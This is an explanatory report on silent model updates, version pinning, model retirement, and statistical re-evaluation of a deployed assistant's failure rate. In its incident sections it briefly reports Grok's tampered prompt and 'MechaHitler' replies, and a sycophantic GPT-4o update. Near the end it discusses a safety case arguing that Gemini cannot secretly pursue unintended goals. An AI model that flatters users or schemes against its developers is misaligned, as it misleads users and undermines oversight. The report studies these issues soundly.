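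xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which told the bot to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not identify the person responsible in its statement, and Gizmodo called it "a real mystery". xAI also said that the edit had bypassed its process for reviewing changes to the prompt, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts.

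In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed an instruction from Grok's prompt on 8 July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, thought the changes to Grok had encouraged the toxic replies.

If xAI's account of the May incident is right, better tests would not have helped, because the edit never went through testing. The charity's system prompt may be just as exposed to untested edits. Anyone with the password can reword a sentence in a minute and make January's estimate invalid, and they may not think of the change as a new version of the assistant.

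### Where the faults were and who noticed them

These reports describe nine harmful changes, not counting Grok's February incident and the small faults in Codex. Only the GPT-4o update changed the model's weights. The other eight changes were to the system around the model, mostly to prompts, settings and server software.

Changes to the system around a model, such as a new prompt, cause more of the incidents, but they are also far more common than changes to the model's weights. A single change to the weights could therefore be much riskier than a single change to the system. During the Codex investigation alone, the team reviewed over 100 changes to one part of its software and removed more than 60 feature switches. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If the five include the April update, it withdrew one in five, though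 with so few cases the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.5% to 72%.

Users were the first to notice the problem in most of these cases, although a few of OpenAI's own testers noticed it before them with GPT-4o. If a company's tests catch a bad change and the company doesn't release it, users never see it and the company has no incident to report. The public reports therefore consist almost entirely of changes that the tests missed or that the company released despite warning signs, so we can't use them to estimate how often tests fail.

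The faults lasted from a few hours (Grok in May) to 34 days (Claude Code's lower reasoning effort). Short faults hardly affect a yearly average. If the charity's failure rate doubled to 4% for four days and was 2% for the rest of the year, the average would be about 2.02%. The figure on its website would be nearly right for the year, but people who wrote in those four days would have faced about twice that failure rate.

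### Changes that nobody reports

To estimate how often updates do harm, we would need a count of all updates, including harmless ones. Even the Codex report covers only what one team checked in a short investigation. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) described "significant optimizations at every major layer" of its systems. OpenAI may have made many of these before releasing GPT-5.6, so they may not all be drift. But any made after the release could have slightly changed customers' results, for better or worse, without becoming an incident.

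Some public notices give customers little information. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* on its status page. The notice listed three parts of the API, and in the first entry OpenAI said only that it was investigating a potential issue. "Degraded performance" on a status page can mean slow or failed requests as well as worse answers, so a customer reading that morning couldn't tell from the notice whether to distrust the replies or just expect delays.

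The published accounts also come from companies that want to keep their customers. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its explanation of the 2025 bugs is detailed and plausible, but outsiders can't check it from the published account. Such accounts also omit any faults that a company found and quietly fixed. Most of the changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected remain unexplained.

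Faults that nobody can see are a bigger gap for the charity. People complained about flattery, forgetfulness, Korean words and praise of Hitler because these are obvious to any reader. If an update made the assistant tell tenants they had 28 days to appeal when they had 14, the letters would look just as good. A tenant who missed the deadline might blame the council or themselves, and the provider would have no complaints to investigate.

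## What pinning a version does and does not fix

Because an update might put wrong deadlines in its letters without anyone noticing, the charity can try to refuse updates by having its software request a pinned snapshot, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, instead of an alias.

Pinning a version prevents planned model changes. A customer pinned to a single OpenAI model would have avoided the swings in delusional replies that Moore and colleagues found from one model to the next. The charity can also test a successor before any tenant uses it, and switch in a quiet month. When a caseworker reports a bad letter, staff can put the same question to the same model and look for the cause.

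Pinning a version also makes results more repeatable, within limits. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, analyzed runs in which four open models approved or declined 50 cases, three times each at temperature zero. For the two Llama models, the decision varied between runs in 2 of 100 model-case pairs, while the wording of the reasons varied in 40. For the two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, the decision varied in 2 pairs and the wording in 24. A pinned assistant should therefore nearly always reach the same conclusion about a tenant's case, though the wording of its letter may vary.

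Setting the temperature to zero is also becoming harder. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its API, and Google deprecated it in July. Customers who want comparable results may have to pin the API version as well as the model.

### What can still change

Pinning a version affects only one of the three drift terms in the ceiling on the failure rate, the share of answers that the system has changed, and it doesn't bring that term to zero. The laptop that kept naming Keir Starmer as Prime Minister was perfectly pinned. When the charity opened its assistant to the public, the failure rate rose from 2% to 4.5% even though the weights stayed the same.

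Filters, routing, numerical precision and server software can all change while a model's pinned name stays the same. A dated identifier would not have protected users from Anthropic's three server bugs in 2025, and the hourly monitoring described earlier found suspected changes even where the published weights had stayed the same. The charity's own system prompt and folder of leaflets can also change, but the charity can keep dated copies of those. Some OpenAI customers have to keep their own copies of prompts, because OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its reusable prompt storage and told them to move the text into their own code.

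### Ten releases behind one name

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model called `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall used the company's public release notes to count ten releases behind that name in nineteen months, so each was current for about two months on average. If the charity had tested `deepseek-chat` in January and then left its software unchanged, the model it tested would probably have been replaced by the end of March.

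DeepSeek kept the model's name so that customers' programs would go on working. It documented the changes, so they were not silent updates, but customers had to read the notes to know about them.

Some providers publish a table showing which snapshot each alias points to. In Google's table for its cloud service, `gemini-2.0-flash` points to `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, but `gemini-2.5-pro` is listed as an alias for itself, so a customer can't tell from that name whether the model is pinned.

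### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether customers can find out what they are getting. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. Four further questions applied to seven hosting companies. They fixed the questions and scoring rules in advance, and backed the scores with more than 270 pieces of evidence from documentation, terms of service and API responses. Where a page had changed, they looked for older copies in the Internet Archive.

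These are some of the results for the nine companies:

| What the company does | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| Puts versions or dates in model names | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety test figures | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in a safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

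The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta had the fewest, with 8.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 names the exact snapshot tested, the final released one, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model that customers call. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discusses `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while API customers call `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The names may well correspond, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced its figures.

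The zero in the last row affects every customer who pins a version. An API returns the model's name with each answer, but the customer has to trust the provider that the name is accurate. Outside testers could supply some of the missing evidence, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict or might restrict benchmarking. Cohere bans it explicitly. The other five rely mostly on clauses about competing products, which would probably not stop a charity from testing its own assistant.

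One author did all the scoring. The other checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. Some of the classifications are difficult. The paper mentions `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias but later describes Anthropic's names from that generation onwards as fixed snapshots. It also gives both three and four as the number of companies that document changes in the behavior of existing versions. A second rater could easily change some of the middle counts by one or two. The counts of zero are probably more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

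The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company swaps models. Users of chat apps, however, cannot pin a version, because none of the seven companies with both a chat app and an API discloses which dated snapshot the app is using.

Replicate, a hosting company, offers a stronger guarantee by labeling each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the files themselves. Any change to the files would produce a different code, so someone who writes down the code in January can ask for exactly that version in December. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent elsewhere in their sample. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that match the code, and the code doesn't determine which chips they run on. A company with secret weights could also publish such codes, though only someone with access to the weights, such as an auditor,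 could check them.

### How long a snapshot lasts

Even a perfect pin lasts only until the provider withdraws the model. Ku and Siddiqui report Siddiqui's census of 22 retired models from three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years.

The census is small, and some of its dates are inexact. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, it uses a planned retirement date of 16 October 2026, although one of Google's APIs kept serving them until the end of November. It also leaves out models that are still running, so long-lived models are the most likely to be missing, which would make the median too low. But if companies now retire models sooner, the median is too high for a model released today.

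Recent notices suggest that the answer depends heavily on the provider. In this table, the first date is the release date or the date in the snapshot's name:

| Model | First date | End date | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
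| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days |

The notice periods for the Gemini models come from Google's release notes, so Google may have told some customers earlier by other means. The date for Gemini 4 Argon comes from a copy of those notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

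Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with no reason in its list. In September, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would continue until further notice, but it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 2 November.

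A model's lifetime starts at its release, not when a customer tests it. GPT-5 was already five months old in January 2026, so if the charity had pinned it then, the pin would last about eleven months.

Some customers can keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI may sell them dedicated capacity for it, and other hosts can keep a model for longer. Amazon, for example, listed one of Cohere's models until 19 August 2026, eleven months after Cohere had retired it. But moving to another host changes the filters and servers, so the charity would still have to test the assistant again.

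### Old names, new models

When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. Google has instead started redirecting requests to another model on its API for developers. Since 8 October, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone there too, and on 15 December requests for Gemini 4 Argon will start going to Gemini 4 Carbon. A name that a customer pinned as a fixed version has in effect become an alias.

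Even within Google, the result of requesting a retired model depends on the endpoint. Google has completely shut down the general-use Gemini 2.5 models on its cloud platform, where such a request typically returns an error. On the developer API, the same request gets an answer from a newer model.

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that rerouting is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces obvious errors on the first day while a rerouted program keeps getting answers from a model that nobody chose. That is right for a reliability estimate. If the charity's assistant stopped working on 1 December, the staff would know at once that the 2% no longer applied. With rerouting, the website could keep showing the figure for months. But a tenant who needs a letter that afternoon may be better off with an untested model than with an error message. Rerouting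 doesn't guarantee an answer either, because the newer models reject some settings that the older ones accepted.

Google announced the dates and the replacements, so these were not silent updates. But the charity still has to follow the release notes, even if it never uses an alias.

### What a forced move does to old test results

The charity can reuse its test questions and answer keys when the model changes, but its past results apply only to the old model. Suppose the staff had tested the same snapshot with 1,000 fresh questions each in January, April and July, and found 20 failures each time. If the users and the facts hadn't changed either, they could pool the results, which would narrow the 95% interval for the failure rate from 1.3%–3.1% to about 1.6%–2.6%. If they were then forced to move to a new model, they would be back to one test and the wider interval. Under the theory of carrying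 evidence across a change, they could reuse a little of the old record, but only if they could justify believing that the new model is no worse.

Short model lifetimes are a much bigger problem for demanding claims. A hospital that sees 100 requests a day needs 300 days without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. A model pinned on its release day, with the median lifetime of about 500 days, would then have about 200 days left. A model withdrawn after eight weeks would have handled only 5,600 requests, which even without a failure would support an upper bound of only about 0.05%. The hospital could never show from live use that this model met its limit, however good the system really was.

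The replacement a provider recommends can behave quite differently from the original model. The hosting company Groq recommends gpt-oss-120b to customers of Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui found that the two models made different decisions on 19 of the 50 cases, or 38% (95% interval 26% to 52%), which is far more than the variation between repeated runs of one model. The older model approved 23 cases and the replacement approved 6. On a task with a single right decision for each case, changing 38% of decisions could raise the failure rate by up to 38 percentage points.

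The comparison has weaknesses. Ku and Siddiqui made it after the fact, from runs designed for another purpose, and the newer model had different settings and a much higher limit on answer length. They also counted how many decisions changed rather than how many were wrong, so the newer model could have been better than the older one. They found a 64% difference for another recommended replacement, but the older model in that pair had approved 49 of the 50 cases, which makes it an odd baseline.

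Even the recommended replacement can change during the notice period. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-5 customers, but an earlier version of its list, quoted in *Clarification needed* on its developer forum, recommended GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol only on 29 September, more than halfway through the six months. If the charity had spent the summer testing GPT-5.5, it could still switch to that model, since OpenAI has not announced a retirement date for it.

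Finetuned models are harder to move, because OpenAI withdraws them together with the models they were built on. A charity that had finetuned GPT-4.1 on its letters would lose that version on 14 January 2027, and from 6 January it could no longer train a new one through the self-service system. OpenAI also set 30 November as the end date for Evals, its tool for storing and running tests, so customers who kept their regression sets there had to move them too.

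After a model is retired, staff can still read its old answers, but they can't ask it anything new. If a tenant complained in 2028 that the assistant had given her worse advice because of her nationality, staff could check by sending her question again with the nationality changed, but only if someone still ran the model. Ku and Siddiqui point out that European law makes providers of high-risk AI systems keep certain documents for ten years, and logs under their control for at least six months, but these rules don't require the model itself to remain available. The charity should therefore run its comparison questions on both models before the old one is retired, and save the full answers as well as the marks.

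### The costs of staying

A pinned snapshot's knowledge becomes more outdated over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's period of most reliable knowledge had ended 22 months before Anthropic retired it. Under the invented lifetimes used earlier for office-holders and appeal rules, the correct answers to about 2.1% of the charity's questions would have changed in that time, slightly more than the charity's entire January failure rate. Search would correct some of those answers. A newer model would also help, but it won't have facts from after its own cutoff.

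A customer who stays on an old version may also miss safety improvements, though later releases aren't reliably safer. OpenAI's October 2025 update made ChatGPT respond much better to people in distress, and anyone who could have frozen the August version would have missed that improvement. But freezing GPT-4o in April 2025 would have spared people several days of flattery, and newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful replies to more of the professional testers' prompts than their predecessors did.

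A pinned model does become easier to attack over time, however, because people find ways around its safeguards and share them. Its failure rate on hostile messages can rise even though its weights never change. The provider can respond with better filters, but these are the kind of unannounced change that customers pin a version to avoid.

A customer who pins a version also misses the quality gains in newer ones. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, 3.6 on 21 July, 3.7 on 13 August and 3.8 on 2 September. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for which Google offers a migration guide from 3.8 Flash, followed on 12 November. Suppose a charity tests each version by marking 1,000 answers, and this takes 50 hours. Testing and adopting each of the last four versions would have taken 200 hours of marking in under four months. Testing only Hydrogen would have taken 50 hours, but the charity's users would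 have had an older model from July to November.

The charity would also struggle to show that a switch had been worthwhile. Suppose a successor fails on 1.5% of questions instead of 2%. By the standard calculation for comparing two proportions, the staff would need two independent samples of about 11,000 questions each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 in each, they could rule out a large increase in failures but not confirm the improvement. This is a reason to skip most releases and switch when there is a clear benefit, such as a much later knowledge cutoff.

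A newer model also doesn't do better at everything. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer complained that only a retired model had handled a particular task accurately, and that Gemini 3 Flash got it wrong 90% of the time. This is one person's account of one task, and the prompt may have suited the old model. The charity could have the same problem with letters to housing officers.

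### Running the model on one's own machines

The most reliable way to pin a model is to download it. Groq can stop serving Llama 3.3 70B, but anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using it and confirm with a content hash that the files haven't changed. People who run their own copy also choose the precision, filters and serving software, and can use the deterministic mode that customers of a hosted endpoint can't turn on.

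This could be decisive for the hospital, because it wouldn't lose the evidence from 300 days of testing if a supplier withdrew the model. That evidence could still go out of date as patients' requests and medical guidelines changed, but the hospital can monitor both itself.

A self-hosted model's outputs can also change. The serving software needs security updates and chips eventually fail, and replacing either can alter the calculations slightly. The hospital therefore has to choose between postponing a security fix and checking the system again. It also has to supply its own filters, and nobody will repair the weights if someone discovers a dangerous fault in them. The strongest GPT, Claude and Gemini models can't be downloaded, so the hospital might have to accept a less capable model to get a stable one.

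Abraham and Bucknall left downloaded models out of the Scorecard because they define silent updates as happening in hosted services. They note that people who deploy open models can modify them substantially. Whoever does so takes on the provider's duty to record each change. For example, if a hospital's technicians quantize its model without telling the clinicians, the hospital has in effect made a silent update.

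The charity probably doesn't need any of this. It has no technicians to look after a server, and renewing its 2% claim takes 1,000 questions, which it can manage about once a year. A pinned snapshot from a provider that gives several months' notice would suit it better, with the snapshot's name and the test date printed next to the 2% on its website.

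## Re-evaluation schedules and triggers

If the charity tests its assistant only once a year, a fault that appears in February could spoil letters until the following January. Staff could find it sooner by testing more often, testing whenever something changes, or marking a few live answers every day. These methods catch different kinds of drift, and their cost depends mainly on how many answers people have to mark.

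### Retesting at fixed intervals

Staff can re-evaluate a model on a fixed schedule without knowing whether the provider has changed it, but to choose the interval they need a rough estimate of how often changes occur. The hourly monitoring described earlier gives three rates to try, including a 95% upper bound for OpenAI, where it detected no changes. If changes occur at random at a constant rate of *λ* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is again $e^{-\lambda t}$.

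| Changes a year | Chance of none in six months | Chance of none in a year | Interval with a 95% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (upper bound for OpenAI) | 80% | 65% | 43 days |
| 0.86 (average) | 65% | 42% | 22 days |
| 2.2 (Fireworks) | 33% | 11% | 9 days |

The 65% chance of six months without a change, calculated from the average rate, is probably too low for most endpoints, because the changes were concentrated on a minority of them. The rates also count harmless changes. If only one change in five did damage, an endpoint with the average rate would have a 92% chance of six months without a damaging change. Nobody has measured the share of changes that do damage, which matters more to the charity than the total number of changes.

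The table also leaves out changes that the monitor can't detect, including new users, new facts and the charity's own edits.

Testing at fixed intervals finds problems late. If a model is tested every six months, the average time between a change and the next test is about three months. Monthly tests would cut this delay to about two weeks, but they need six times as much marking.

### How many answers to mark

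Each test also has to be large enough to reveal the rise that the charity cares about. For two independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the 5% significance level requires about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

answers in each sample, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². At three minutes an answer, the marking takes this long:

| Rise in the failure rate | Answers per round | Hours of marking |
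|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 57 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 | 110 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 190 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 1,200 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 12,000 |

Using the same questions each time can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose an update turns 2.5% of the answers from pass to fail and 0.5% from fail to pass, which raises the failure rate from 5% to 7%. Because only 3% of the marks have changed, about 590 questions would be enough to detect the rise. The charity would need somewhat more, because some marks change by chance even when the model stays the same.

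### Retesting after a change

The charity could write a list of events that trigger re-evaluation instead of following a calendar. The list could include the charity's own edits, new groups of users, a provider's notice, an alarm from the hourly monitor, or a date when facts are likely to change, such as an election.

At the average rate, the monitor would prompt 0.86 tests a year. If each test used 1,140 answers, marking would take about 49 hours a year, compared with 114 hours for a test every six months. Staff could also start testing within days of the change. But this approach works only for changes that somebody notices.

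Chishti and colleagues propose that customers turn such tests into release gates. The customer writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements, sorts its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocks an update if any group falls short. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format 100% of its structured data correctly and commit no security violations. Scoring each group separately helps because a good average can hide poor results in one category. In their small trial with Claude models, database and login code stayed fairly stable, while structured data changed more.

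Thresholds are hard to set because a model's score on a limited number of prompts varies by chance. Suppose a group has 100 prompts and the gate requires more than 95 passes. A model with a true pass rate of 96% meets the requirement but would fail the gate about 37% of the time, while a model with a true pass rate of 93% would get through about 16% of the time. Requiring 100% has a similar problem, since by the rule of three, 100 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and list calibration as an open problem.

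A gate also requires control over when the update takes effect. The charity can hold back a new snapshot until it passes, but if the provider has already changed the servers behind the old one, a failed check can only prompt staff to switch to a fallback.

*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from recordings that a speaker was a child. During the study, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview with gpt-audio. In 94% of attempts on one set of clips, the old model refused to say whether the speaker was over 13. The new model refused every time, though the researchers can't rule out that the audio never reached it. The old model rarely refused on a second set of recordings, so a company that tested it only on those could have expected a working age check. The researchers didn't run the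 new model on the second set.

A fault in the researchers' own software did more damage. An old version of the library that sent recordings to Google's Gemini encoded them twice, which made them unreadable. Gemini still answered confidently, estimating an average age of 36.8 for children whose mean age was 7.4. After a library update, its estimate for one seven-year-old went from 48 to 7. The charity should therefore treat an update to its own software libraries as a trigger for re-evaluation, even when the model and prompt are the same.

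### Triggers for providers

Customers can act on a change sooner if providers have to disclose it. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger applies when a change moves test scores past a set threshold, substantially alters what the model refuses, or introduces a dangerous new ability. The provider must fully evaluate the system again.
- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a calibrated amount. The provider must update its documentation.
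- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the reasoning budget. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

We can check the proposal against past incidents. Component triggers would have covered two of the three Claude Code changes in spring 2026, the lower reasoning effort and the instruction to write less. They would probably have missed the third, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, because nobody meant to change that behavior. A drift trigger could have caught the bug, but only if the test left a session idle for an hour. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have set off a capability trigger based on refusals and dangerous abilities, but it might have set off a drift trigger if the test prompts invited flattery.

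Component triggers seem the most useful of the three for the charity, because they would let it decide which changes to test. But judging by the number of changes OpenAI reviewed for Codex, they would also produce many notices, and most customers couldn't do 57 hours of marking after each one. Customers would need to know which changes were likely to matter, and Abraham and Bucknall don't set thresholds for that.

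### Marking live answers continuously

Marking live answers can reveal all three sources of drift, because it uses current questions, the current system and current facts. But it is hard to tell whether a few bad answers are due to drift or chance. Suppose the charity marks a fresh sample each month and tests it for a change at the 5% significance level. Even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

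Testing the accumulated results every day has the same fault. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an ordinary statistical limit meant to be wrong 10% of the time. When they recalculated it as results came in, the share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks keeps false alarms within that limit but makes the test less sensitive.

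Sequential tests allow people to look after every answer without this problem. A simple one works like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is at most 2%:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Double the score after each bad answer.
3. Multiply it by 0.96/0.98, just under 0.98, after each good answer.
4. Raise an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is 2%, the score does not rise on average, since the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the test runs. If the true rate is 4% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 400 marked answers on average.

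This assumes that the old failure rate is known exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for its uncertainty and for a tolerated rise. Their test raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $U_0$ is an upper confidence limit on the failure rate in the original test, $L_t$ is a lower limit on the live failure rate that remains valid at every look, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated rise. The test's chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most the sum of the error chances for the two limits.

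For the charity, $U_0$ is about 3.1%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the test is designed to detect a live failure rate above 4.1%, and a doubling from 2% to 4% falls below that threshold. A larger January test would help, as would an absolute limit, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow. For example, the charity could promise a failure rate of at most 3% and test live answers against that limit.

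The method responds only to harmful changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and gave them to a model trained on clean ones. Moving the digit within the picture was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate past their limit, although people would probably find it the least troublesome. A monitor that detected only unusual images could have raised alarms about the harmless distortions too.

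### Long records and slow alarms

A long run of good results can delay an alarm. When the failure rate varies over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test its average since monitoring began. If the charity's rate is 2% for 300 days and then jumps to 6%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 3%.

One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. For the betting score, this means never letting it fall below 1. With this method, a false alarm will eventually occur. If the error rate stayed at 2%, false alarms would be nearly 4,000 marked answers apart on average. A rise to 4% would take about 300 answers to detect, and a rise to 10% about 60. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected detection delay that shrinks as the increase in errors grows.

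Marking three answers a day comes to about 1,100 a year, roughly the same work as one annual round. The charity would then notice a doubling after about 100 days on average and a rise to 10% after about 20. It could expect a false alarm every three or four years.

### The need for correct marks

All these tests require marks showing which answers were wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the marks to arrive late and to cover only some of the answers, but somebody still has to supply them. The outcome of a letter to a housing officer may not be known for months. Staff also have to mark a random sample of answers. If they mark only the letters that people complain about, the measured failure rate will be far too high, and it will still leave out wrong deadlines that nobody notices.

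An AI grader can reduce the work if people keep checking it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many AI marks with a few human ones. In its simplest form, their estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde{\ell}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - \tilde{\ell}_i)$$

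The first term is the share of failures that the AI grader finds among *N* answers that only it has marked. The second is the average difference between the human marks, $\ell$, and the AI marks, $\tilde{\ell}$, on *n* answers that both have marked. Suppose the grader marks 5% of 1,000 answers as failures. On another 100, it fails four and the staff fail two. The second term is then minus two percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 5% to 3%. This correction keeps the grader's bias out of the estimate, but the estimate is less precise if the grader is poor.

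Adding AI marks saved a modest amount of human work. Zhang and colleagues monitored a small question-answering model with one human mark and 15 AI marks at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average failure rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human marks alone and at about step 500 with AI marks added. In a comparison of graders, the strongest, GPT-4.1, brought the alarm forward to about step 450. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have meant longer delays.

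### Claims that people can afford to keep current

The charity can keep a claim such as "about 2%, and we would probably notice if it doubled" up to date with the hourly monitor, a list of triggers and about an hour of marking a week, plus an extra round after a serious change. Noticing a rise from 2% to 3% would take more than three times as much marking.

Checking a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 1,200 hours of human marking per round, which is most of a full-time job for a year. Checks at this rate are feasible mainly where a program can do the marking, for example by running code or checking a format. At one in 10,000, a round would take one person about seven years, so the hospital can't keep such a claim current by having people mark answers. It would do better to arrange its work so that one wrong answer can't do harm by itself, for instance by having a pharmacist check every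 dose.

### What developers have committed to

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess the risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Although these harms are far more severe than everyday errors, the frameworks show how companies choose when to test their models again.

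OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, but this schedule does not require a full retest each time. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under Europe's code of practice. The company also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risks have changed.

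Many frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in nine companies' policies. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical ones. If a model stays under an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay under the critical one.

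In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* questioned this assumption. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind's argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not able to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers examined it about one day a week for three months. They recommended that reviewers ask how long such a safety case remains valid, and why.

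The reviewers were concerned that developers are working to improve some of the abilities that would make this argument fail. They wanted the case to specify what behavior would invalidate it. This is reasonable, because the gap between an alert threshold and a critical one protects people only if abilities grow slowly enough between tests. However, the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release.

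OpenAI now also ties reviews to stages of development. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another review before public release. These reviews happen when more people gain access to a model, but they don't set a date for retesting it after public release.

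New evidence can also change an assessment. OpenAI first thought its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* concluded after more tests that it did. The rules can go out of date too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considers its original safety framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI has promised to review its governance framework at least once a year.

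Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether companies keep such promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median was 18%, and the highest score was Anthropic's 34%. They criticized phrases such as "may consider" and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. They scored written commitments, so a company could do more or less testing than its framework requires.

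### Legal duties after an update

In the European Union, the duties depend on the kind of system. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its code of practice. Under OpenAI's implementation of the code, the company must update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Further training, a riskier use or a serious incident could all have that effect.

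Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 43 will require a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

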